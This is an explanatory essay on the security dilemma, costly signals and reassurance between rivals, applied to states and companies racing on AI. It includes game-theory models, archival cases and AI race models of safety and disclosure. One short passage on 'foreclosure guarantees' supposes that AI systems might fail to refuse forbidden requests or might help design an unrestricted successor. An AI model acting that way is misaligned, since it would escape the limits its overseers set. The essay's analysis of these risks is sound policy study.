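Jervis's two conditions, whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers buy the same weapons as aggressors and may strike first | The security dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe at once |
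| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and offensive weapons give warning of it | Doubly stable: security seekers need no offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, in which attack is easier than defence and the same forces can be used for either. It would have been doubly stable, he thinks, if its leaders had understood their weapons. He places most periods of history in the case where defence is easier but armies can still be used for both. Observers in those periods can still learn something about a state's aims from how much it spends on arms, though a state may spend heavily only because it is frightened.

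How much a nuclear force reveals about its owner's aims depends on the weapons in it. A missile in a silo can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the other side's silos in a first strike, so a large force of them reveals little. When Jervis wrote in 1978, missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines. A state that wanted to destroy a rival's missile submarines needed separate anti-submarine forces, which the rival could look for. But those forces also had a defensive use, since the United States wanted to protect shipping from Soviet submarines in a long war.

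Few weapons are easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which sound defensive, to cover the battlefield. Forts can also help an attacker by freeing its army to invade somewhere else. The German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter Germany and would rethink their foreign policies.

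Observers also misjudge what a rival needs. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so the American refusal to accept 70% looked like a wish to keep that option. But the United States could not protect the Philippines without also being able to threaten Japan's home waters. The Japanese were right about what the American fleet could do, but Washington's position was also consistent with wanting to defend what it had.

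Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separates offensive forces that a state needs for its own safety from those it could do without. A state that can only protect an ally by attacking will buy offensive weapons whether or not it is greedy, so those weapons are weak evidence of greed. Optional offensive forces are better evidence but not conclusive, because a government may have bought them to trade away in arms control talks or under pressure from its own armed services.

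Glaser also points out that a state can be greedy and insecure at the same time. The calculation above allowed only for a rival that was one or the other. Evidence that a rival is insecure therefore does not rule out greed. If it is both, making it safer removes one of its reasons to attack but leaves the other.

Jervis's doubly stable case is less informative about a rival's aims than it looks. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive forces, including the greedy ones. G and S are then nearly equal, and a state would have to make a very large concession to stand out. When attack has the advantage, standing out is dangerous. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when the two kinds of force differ and neither has the advantage. The difficulty of revealing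 motives matters less where defence is very strong, because a greedy rival that cannot attack successfully is not an urgent problem, but it matters a good deal if the advantage might shift.

### Can intentions be known at all?

Some scholars think governments should give up on this kind of inference. Mearsheimer holds that states must "assume the worst" about each other's intentions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes that phrase in her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which tests his view against archival evidence. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions.

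Rosato's 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, explains why a rival's aims are hard to infer. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful until they are ready, and peaceful states have reason to look dangerous to deter attack. Rosato thinks all states follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal their capacities and plans until they can act on them. Shared values do not help much either. In the First World War, Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States, and Rosato counts all five as liberal powers.

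Even a correct reading of a state's goals may not be enough, because a state seeking security may plan to achieve it by eliminating its rivals. Intentions can also change when leaders are replaced or reconsider, as Jervis warned, or when technology creates new options.

The historical record gives Rosato some support. Even with access to the archives, scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being astonished to find that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. In a later book, Rosato argues that even great powers thought to have trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, kept struggling for advantage.

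*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains replies to Rosato. Glaser's and Kydd's earlier models already suggest an answer to much of his case: a state can act well on evidence that falls far short of proof. Rosato asks whether great powers can be confident of each other's intentions, but a security seeker choosing between restraint and racing needs to know only whether the probability that its rival is greedy is below its trust threshold. In the second row of the table above, the rival's restraint lowers that probability from 50% to 11%. That is still too high for confidence, but it is low enough for the state to choose restraint if its threshold is 17%, 20% or 33%, though not if it is 9%.

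Assuming the worst also has a drawback that Mearsheimer's rule does not account for. A state that arms because it is unsure of its rival's aims gives that rival a reason to become more suspicious, as in Kydd's model. If the rival was a security seeker, the state's caution has made its own position worse.

Rosato objects that great powers seldom show meaningful restraint, because it leaves them exposed and makes them look weak. If so, observers will rarely have restraint to use as evidence, but an act that greedy states almost never perform is very informative when it does happen. He also points to the disarmament conference of 1932, where governments failed to agree on which weapons were offensive. Jervis is less pessimistic about the conferences of that period, since most delegations did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

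Several weak clues might also add up to a strong one, an argument Rosato addresses in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his later book. Five independent observations, each as weak as the build-up in the first row of the table, would raise the probability of greed from 50% to 78%. But clues about a rival are seldom independent. Five photographs of the same factory, or five speeches from the same propaganda department, are closer to one observation than to five.

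Rosato's argument is strongest when it concerns future intentions. If a peaceful government has a 2% chance each year of giving way to a greedy one that then stays in power, the chance that this has happened within ten years is about 18%, even if everyone judges the current government's intentions correctly. A rival can accept that risk if it would see the new government arming and have time to respond. If the new government could act at once with existing weapons, the current government's peaceful intentions would offer little reassurance. The sceptics are therefore right that certainty is impossible, but whether this makes conflict "virtually inevitable", as Rosato says of the United States and China, depends on how much doubt each side can safely tolerate.

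### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence governments relied on in three cases. She did not try to assess who had read the rival correctly. All the observers were in Britain or the United States, because the records of non-democratic governments were not good enough for such a study.

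| Case | What leaders mostly relied on | What intelligence estimates mostly relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s | German actions, meetings with Hitler and his private assurances | The pace of German rearmament and the military balance |
| The Carter administration and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad and, for Carter, his dealings with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev | Soviet strategic forces |
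| The second Reagan administration and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Soviet concessions, domestic reforms and personal impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev | Soviet strategic forces |

In early 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although their growth would have helped his case for a tougher policy. Brzezinski came to see Soviet involvement in Africa as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as an attempt to exploit opportunities.

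Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna that June and believed they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive and did not change his mind.

By 1988 Reagan no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", after Gorbachev had accepted an unequal reduction in medium-range missiles, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Reagan also took seriously gestures that required little of the Soviet Union. He had handed Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to emigrate, and some of them began to receive exit permits. American estimates of Soviet military strength did not fall until late 1989, so lower estimates cannot explain why he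 changed his mind.

Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defence until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a greedy Soviet leader would have done the same things has no reason to update. Yarhi-Milo suspects that such judgements are not entirely rational, because people who expect hostility tend to explain away evidence against it, and people remember a vivid meeting better than statistics.

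The intelligence services had a different weakness. They inferred a rival's aims from its weapons because they knew most about weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces and then using the predicted forces to judge Soviet intentions.

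These cases count against the claim that leaders simply assume the worst, but they don't show that leaders judge intentions well. Neville Chamberlain's reliance on Hitler's private word is a warning against trusting personal impressions. The cases also suggest that an inspection scheme could work as planned and change intelligence estimates without changing the president's mind. Inspectors mostly count and measure things, which is the kind of evidence that intelligence services use and leaders often set aside.

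### Why AI is harder to read

Jervis observed that a new railway alarms neighbouring states more if it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose can then explain it. In 1906 Britain rejected a Russian complaint about British activities in part of Persia, replying that the district could matter to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India or put pressure on Britain. Both inferences depend on the railway or district having no innocent use.

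AI almost always has an innocent use. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a system that plans air strikes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a network's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. A cheaper way to train models makes every later use cheaper, whatever its purpose. A peaceful country with money and chips would therefore build large data centres too. If a greedy rival would build them with probability 0.95 and a security seeker with probability 0.9, seeing them raises the probability that the rival is greedy from 50% to only 51%. This overlap between civilian and military uses also makes inspection harder, since a data centre of military interest may hold many commercial secrets.

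Restraint is also hard to interpret. As the case of China showed, a country may hold back because it does not want dominance or because it cannot get enough chips.

AI may also shorten the warning a state gets before an attack. A state that wanted to attack with tanks had to build them first, which took time and was hard to hide. A government with a capable model and access to the right networks might switch it from defence to attack just by changing its instructions. Where this is possible, seeing the model do defensive work today is weak evidence that it will still be doing so next month.

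AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. Nobody yet knows which column it belongs in, because that depends on how much a lead in AI would help an attacker. If a small lead proves decisive, even two security seekers might build as fast as they can, as in Fearon's model, and their speed would reveal very little about either one's aims.

### Evidence that can still separate greed from fear

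A frightened state and a greedy one may have the same chips and models but use them differently. An action helps reveal a rival's aims only if one kind of state would take it more often than the other.

| What to look for | Why it might separate the two types | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Where a government deploys AI | Some uses protect only its own networks and territory, while others help only an attack | Software can move between military units quickly and out of sight |
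| Doctrine, training and exercises | Many people have to rehearse a large attack | Governments write published doctrine partly for foreign readers |
| What it does with software flaws | Reporting a flaw to the software's maker protects everyone, while hoarding it keeps an attack possible | Security seekers also hoard flaws for spying |
| Spending that commerce cannot explain | A civilian motive drops out | Fear remains as a motive |
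| Opportunities it declines | A greedy actor gives up something it wants | The rival may be waiting for a better moment |

How a rival handles software flaws is a promising test of its aims, because attacks that exploit those flaws depend on secrecy. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and an attacker's knowledge of a flaw loses its value once the software's maker repairs it. A government that used AI to find thousands of flaws and then reported nearly all of them would be giving up a great deal of offensive power. Outsiders could see the reports, though not the flaws it kept back.

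Official doctrine is weaker evidence of a rival's aims than exercises and orders are, because soldiers who have to carry out a plan need to know what it is. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* finds that Chinese party documents are often light on concrete details. One of them sets the goal of turning the armed forces into "world-class forces" by the middle of the century, which a government could want for almost any reason. Doctrine is stronger evidence when a government gives something up to change it, for example by disbanding a unit that had trained for attack.

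Declined opportunities can be the best evidence of a rival's aims, but only if the rival could have gained something by taking them. Suppose a greedy state would seize a particular advantage 80% of the time and a security seeker 20% of the time. Seeing the rival decline it then lowers the probability of greed from 50% to 20%. If the greedy state is still weak and prefers to wait, it might seize the advantage only 30% of the time, and the same observation lowers the probability only to 47%. Rosato's point about concealment conflicts here with Kydd's finding that weak states may hold back to show good intentions. Both can be true of different weak states, and an observer who sees only the restraint cannot tell whether a state is concealing greed or showing good intentions.

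AI companies can judge each other in the same way. A developer that delays a profitable model after a failed safety test, with a competitor close behind, gives up something that a company determined to win would want to keep. The delay would say little about the developer's aims if the model did not work, because the developer would give up nothing by waiting. In both industry and diplomacy, restraint is the strongest evidence of a rival's aims when the rival could already gain by acting and has little to gain by waiting.

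## Showing a rival that one's own aims are limited

A security seeker can show a rival that its aims are limited by giving up something that a greedy actor would want to keep. This is a *costly signal*, an action that gives a rival evidence of the sender's type because one type would lose more by taking it than the other would. But a concession big enough to convince a rival may also be big enough for a greedy rival to exploit.

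### How large the first concession should be

Kydd's 1997 model showed how rational states can become more suspicious of each other by arming. In work from 2000 and 2005, he modelled how they might overcome that suspicion. Two players interact over two rounds. In the first, they choose between restraint and racing, and each sees what the other did. In the second, they choose again, usually over something more important. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the model with these second-round payoffs.

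| Outcome for one player | Security seeker | Greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −1 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which represents the stakes of the first round. If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second.

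A security seeker and a greedy player lose the same amount if a rival exploits their restraint. But a greedy player that holds back also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, which a security seeker doesn't want anyway. A greedy player is therefore always less willing to hold back, and a well-chosen first round reveals this difference.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker. In a single round, a security seeker with these payoffs would not show restraint, because it needs that chance to be at least one half. A second round makes restraint more attractive, because holding back in the first round can win cooperation in the second. The next table gives each type's expected total from both rounds. It assumes that other security seekers hold back in the first round, that other greedy players race, and that everyone judges a player's type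 by its first move.

| First-round stakes α | Security seeker holds back | Security seeker races | Greedy player holds back | Greedy player races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At stakes of 0.2, a greedy player does better by pretending to be peaceful and cheating in the second round, so its restraint would not show that it is peaceful. At stakes of 3, even a security seeker races, because it could lose too much in the first round. At stakes of 1, the security seeker holds back and the greedy player races. Game theorists call this a *separating* equilibrium because the two types reveal themselves by acting differently.

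In a *pooling* equilibrium, security seekers and greedy players act the same way, so neither side learns the other's type. If trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, everyone holds back at first, and security seekers cooperate in the second round only because they already trusted the other side. If trust is low and the stakes are high, everyone races. If trust and stakes are both low, greedy players sometimes imitate security seekers, so restraint is only weak evidence of limited aims.

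Let t be the probability that the rival is a security seeker. With these payoffs, and t below one half, the types separate when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

α has to fall between two limits. Below the lower limit, a greedy player would rather pretend to be a security seeker, and above the upper limit, a real security seeker would not take the risk. When t is one third, any α from 0.67 to 2 will work. When t is 10%, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25, and when t is 5%, between 0.10 and 0.11.

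The range never disappears entirely, so Kydd could say that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But when governments are very suspicious, the range is extremely narrow, and they would have to find it without knowing each other's payoffs. Critics such as Montgomery and Rosato doubt that suitable conditions often arise. Kydd also sets aside the equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds, arguing that sufficiently trusting players would not settle for it.

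### Testing the model on students

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for money at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, players learned their own type and the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if right, and said how confident they were.

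Restraint was better evidence of limited aims when the stakes were higher, as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, security seekers sent under 60% of the cooperative signals. Since about half of all players were security seekers, a partner's restraint was only weak evidence that the partner was one. At the highest stakes, their share was nearly 85%. Players became more trusting after a cooperative signal at high stakes than after one at low stakes. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

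Pairs of security seekers cooperated far less often than the model predicts. According to the model, they should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40% across the levels of stakes. Even with high trust, it peaked at 54%. With low trust, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, where reassurance should have worked best.

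Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified, and it cost them money. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, a security seeker could expect $0.91 from first-round restraint and $0.65 from racing. Across the conditions where restraint was the better choice, security seekers raced 43% of the time. Where a costly signal should have worked, those who raced also learned less from a partner's restraint. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back. Playing more games did not change their behaviour.

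Yoder and Haynes tested students, but they argue that experienced policymakers would probably follow the model more closely. They are therefore fairly confident that costlier signals persuade better, and less confident that the low rates of cooperation would carry over to governments. Many of their subjects studied economics and may have understood the incentives better than most people would.

Governments also face a harder problem than the students did. The students knew the exact payoffs and odds of meeting a greedy partner, and their mistakes cost them less than a dollar. But governments can talk, consult advisers and repeat a concession that fails the first time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the size of a concession matters, but a poor guide to how often reassurance would succeed between states. A single gesture may still fail, even with a peaceful rival.

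### Gorbachev's troop cuts

In December 1988, Gorbachev made the West an offer much like Kydd's first-round concession. In *Speech to the United Nations, 1988* (Gorbachev 1988), he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. It would also withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units from those countries.

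An army needs tanks and river-crossing equipment more for invading Western Europe than for staying where it is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, the six divisions Gorbachev planned to withdraw made up more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe, while the 50,000 troops who would leave were about 10% of the total there. He was giving up a much larger share of his means of attack than of his soldiers, which a leader planning to invade would have been reluctant to do.

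Gorbachev could also take the risk because Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's, but that advantage made the offer less convincing in Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people under arms and too few recruits to maintain a force of that size. It also raised the question of whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. The recruit shortage was a good reason not to treat the cut of 500,000 troops as a costly signal, since a greedy leader short of recruits might have made the same cut. But it does not explain why such a leader would disband tank divisions stationed near the border with the West.

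American officials were slow to revise their views. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988) quoted a senior Pentagon official who called the Soviet troop cut "promising" but wanted to study what lay behind it. Some worries applied even if the concession was sincere. Other military sources feared that it would make NATO allies complacent. Similarly, according to declassified cables cited by the National Security Archive (2018), Italian officials told an American envoy that the public's shrinking fear of the Soviet Union would make it hard to maintain defence spending.

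The offer also came during a change of president. Ronald Reagan largely trusted Gorbachev, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, was choosing more sceptical advisers. When the three men met on the day of the speech, Bush said that he would need "a little time to review the issues". As he took office in January 1989, some in his administration thought Gorbachev was trying to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. A History News Network account of the declassified papers concludes that at least a year of arms reductions was lost because of the delay.

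That verdict benefits from hindsight. In December 1988 the tanks were still in place and the Soviet Union had until 1991 to move them, so Gorbachev had mostly offered a promise. Breaking it would have embarrassed him, but Western governments could not treat it as a completed withdrawal until they had seen the units leave. Kydd argues that Gorbachev's reassurance succeeded because of costly acts such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. Such acts take time, and a new president may not share his predecessor's trust.

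### When words are enough

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it requires no sacrifice and leaves everyone's options unchanged. If a lie would work as well as the truth, a rival has no reason to believe the message. But lying can have bad consequences for the liar, even in cheap talk.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a job applicant who claims to be an experienced pilot. The claim is more believable than most boasts, because an applicant who lied might have to fly the plane. Trager applies the same reasoning to diplomacy. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had not moved troops or made a public commitment, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria.

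The reply was believable because it risked pushing Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so even a mild warning was evidence that Austria mattered to it.

This mechanism is much better suited to threats than to reassurance. Bluffing with threats is discouraged because a rival that believes a threat may arm or find allies. A greedy actor, however, benefits when its rival believes a promise of peace and relaxes. Trager also finds that a state determined to fight may say nothing in order to catch its rival unprepared, so the absence of threats is not good evidence of peaceful aims.

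Words can still help two security seekers who are close to trusting each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) presents a model in which a tiny chance of meeting a greedy government can make an arms race certain. Fear spreads from the toughest governments to milder ones, as in the chain Acharya and Ramsay describe, but here governments are unsure of each other's private preferences rather than of the advantage of racing.

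Baliga and Sjöström use a model with three kinds of government to explain how talk can prevent a race driven by misread intentions. A very tough government, which is greedy, always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will. A fairly tough one wants to match its rival, so it most wants to know what the rival will do. In equilibrium, the fairly tough government says it is a hawk, and the other two say they are doves. The hawk message makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty.

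A normal government that hears a dovish message knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. If very tough governments are rare enough, it can safely hold back from arming. In the full model, talk lowers the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

Yet the most dangerous governments claim the same peaceful aims as the most peaceful ones. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of keeping it. Baliga and Sjöström call this an "insincere dovish strategy". Their result depends on such governments being rare. Talk does not help if the advantage of moving first is so large that even ordinary governments would exploit a rival's restraint. It also cannot fix a race caused by faulty warning systems, since each side may honestly report peaceful aims and still react to a false alarm.

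*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how a leader can reveal cooperative aims just by announcing them, if companies under strong competition then make expensive changes in expectation of a deal. This could work for a trade agreement but is less promising for a secret weapons programme, where companies may have nothing to adjust.

Where trust is low and greedy actors are not rare, costly signals are the better option. Yoder and Haynes point out that the two countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model can use only cheap talk, so the result that both always race does not rule out reassurance through costly concessions.

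### Promising not to dominate with AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. They doubt that AI could let the United States impose its will on every other country indefinitely, but a rival that feared the United States was close to building such AI might start a preventive war.

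They consider four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the United States would pay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it broke its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it did later | Research already done on making AI systems obey limits |
| Installment | Later, whatever it did | A commitment to keep funding that research |
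| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it kept its promise | Money or computer chips held by a third party |

Sunk costs fail here because a greedy government would accept higher ones than a restrained government would. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States worse off by 30, and dominance would be worth 100 to a greedy American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. The greedy one would give up as much as 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the greedy government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

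In Kydd's model, the greedy player was less willing to hold back because it could gain by exploiting its rival immediately. Here, the greedy player has nothing to exploit yet, so it loses nothing by waiting. The future prize is so large that almost any concession today falls below Kydd's lower limit.

Tying hands and reducible costs work differently because the United States would be penalized only if it broke its promise. A penalty above 100 would make even the greedy government keep its word, so the rival would be safe from either government even though it would not learn which one it faced.

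It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise to an adversary large enough. American voters may not want to punish a president for doing so, especially if the country gained from it. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would increase the political penalty at home. But a 2014 bill to reform war powers applied only to combat operations lasting more than a week, and an attack with AI-enabled weapons might be over sooner.

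Reducible costs do not depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might still try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, and the host could destroy the chips first.

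#### Changing power and changing aims

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect all these measures. The first is that power may shift. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made the country many times richer, and foreign governments can't punish a state that no longer needs them. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, with an unusually large shift in power.

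The other problem, as Jervis and Rosato warned, is that aims may change. Here even the same officials may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. If fighting now would cost the rival c, and domination later would cost it V, it will refrain from a preventive war only if the probability p that a restrained government turns aggressive satisfies

p ≤ c / V.

If a rival loses 30 by fighting and 300 by being dominated, the limit is 10%. If the risk of a lasting greedy takeover is 2% a year, as in the earlier example, the cumulative risk passes that limit in the sixth year. Appointing officials with a record of restraint does little to reduce this risk, because they can leave. A large enough penalty is more reliable because it would also restrain a later government, unless that government valued dominance more than the penalty's designers had expected.

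#### Removing the option

The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the capabilities to help attack another country, or that refuse to help even when the government asks. It could also build weapons that fire only after an attack, or that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace.

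A rule about location is easier to build and check than a rule about who attacked first, because either side might deceive the system about who did. But developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests that break either kind of rule. A system that stays within its limits might still help to invent a conventional weapon or design a successor without limits. The rival would also need extensive inspection to be sure that no secret system existed. For now, these guarantees are mostly research proposals.

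#### Reassuring an uncertain rival

Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure whether the danger is real. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get that advantage first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to dominate. The combined risk is 15%, which is above the 10% limit. If American measures lowered the last probability from 50% to 30%, the risk would fall to 9% and the rival would have no reason to attack. The measures would not have to prove that the United States was harmless, which is why Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might be enough.

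The measures also have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power. If other rivals do the same, a pledge that covers only the government's own systems would leave much of the fear in place.

Reassurance can also backfire by revealing too much. If the Pentagon suddenly promised to use AI-designed weapons only in self-defence, or opened its most secret weapons programmes to more scrutiny by Congress, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. It could then race harder or attack sooner. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because the rival would have only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. But a rival that had thought the technology was far away could end up more frightened.

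## Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to decide which secrets to reveal, and a badly chosen disclosure can speed up the race. The effect depends largely on what the information is about.

Information about an actor's aims, if believed, makes a rival less likely to think that the actor is greedy. Information about capabilities, such as a model's test scores or the number of missiles in service, shows a rival how far ahead or behind it is, which may calm or alarm it. Sharing safety methods helps a rival avoid accidents and usually reveals little about who is winning. Notice of planned activities, such as a military exercise or the release of a new AI model, helps a rival distinguish a routine event from the start of an attack. Such notice is also easy to check, because the rival only has to wait and see whether events match it.

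Capabilities are the hardest to decide about, since the same fact can make one race safer and another more dangerous.

### How knowing the gap changes a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are racing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each state has a capability x, which lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is

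k = x − s.

State i beats state j with probability

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.5 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when m is 2 and a 99% chance when m is 10.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state gets 0 after a disaster. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − η. Emery-Xu and colleagues call η *enmity*. When η is 1, the rival's success is as bad for a state as a disaster.

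Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth ηs to it, so it gains mηsε/4. But it wins half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/2. The two effects balance when

s = 2 / (mη).

If this is more than 1, both states choose full safety, as happens when η is 0.9 and m is 2. When m is 10 at the same η, each state chooses a safety level of only 0.22, and the race ends in disaster 78% of the time.

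Solving the same equations for unequal states gives the following probabilities of disaster, again with η at 0.9.

| Gap in capability, known to both | Decisiveness m = 2 | Decisiveness m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% |

In the decisive race, a leader with a large lead can be careful and still expect to win. The laggard still cuts corners, but it wins only about one time in ten, so its carelessness seldom matters. When m is 2, luck plays such a large part that neither state gains much by cutting corners.

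Suppose each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A capable state expects to be ahead and is careful, while a weak one expects to be behind and takes risks. The danger comes mainly from races in which a weak state wins. If both capabilities become public, the danger comes instead from races between states with similar capabilities, whether high or low. Disclosure therefore reduces competition between rivals that turn out to be far apart in capability, but intensifies it between those that turn out to be close.

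Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. As m falls, two close rivals quickly stop cutting corners, because giving up safety adds less and less to their chance of winning. States that cannot see each other adjust more slowly.

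Decisiveness is probably low early in a technology's development and higher once researchers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. If AI develops in the same way, openness about capabilities would do good in the early years but could do harm later. Governments may also overestimate decisiveness because of hype, and cut corners for an advantage that does not exist.

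### The earlier result

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, an older model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger tends to grow as the teams learn more, and called this "the curse of too much information". Their set-up is nearly the same, with performance again equal to capability minus safety, but the team with the highest performance always wins.

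They also considered what happens when no team knows even its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but nobody can choose it as a policy because developers test their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Making capabilities public raises the risk in the first row, barely changes it in the second and fourth, and lowers it in the third, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill. The curse therefore had exceptions even in the original model.

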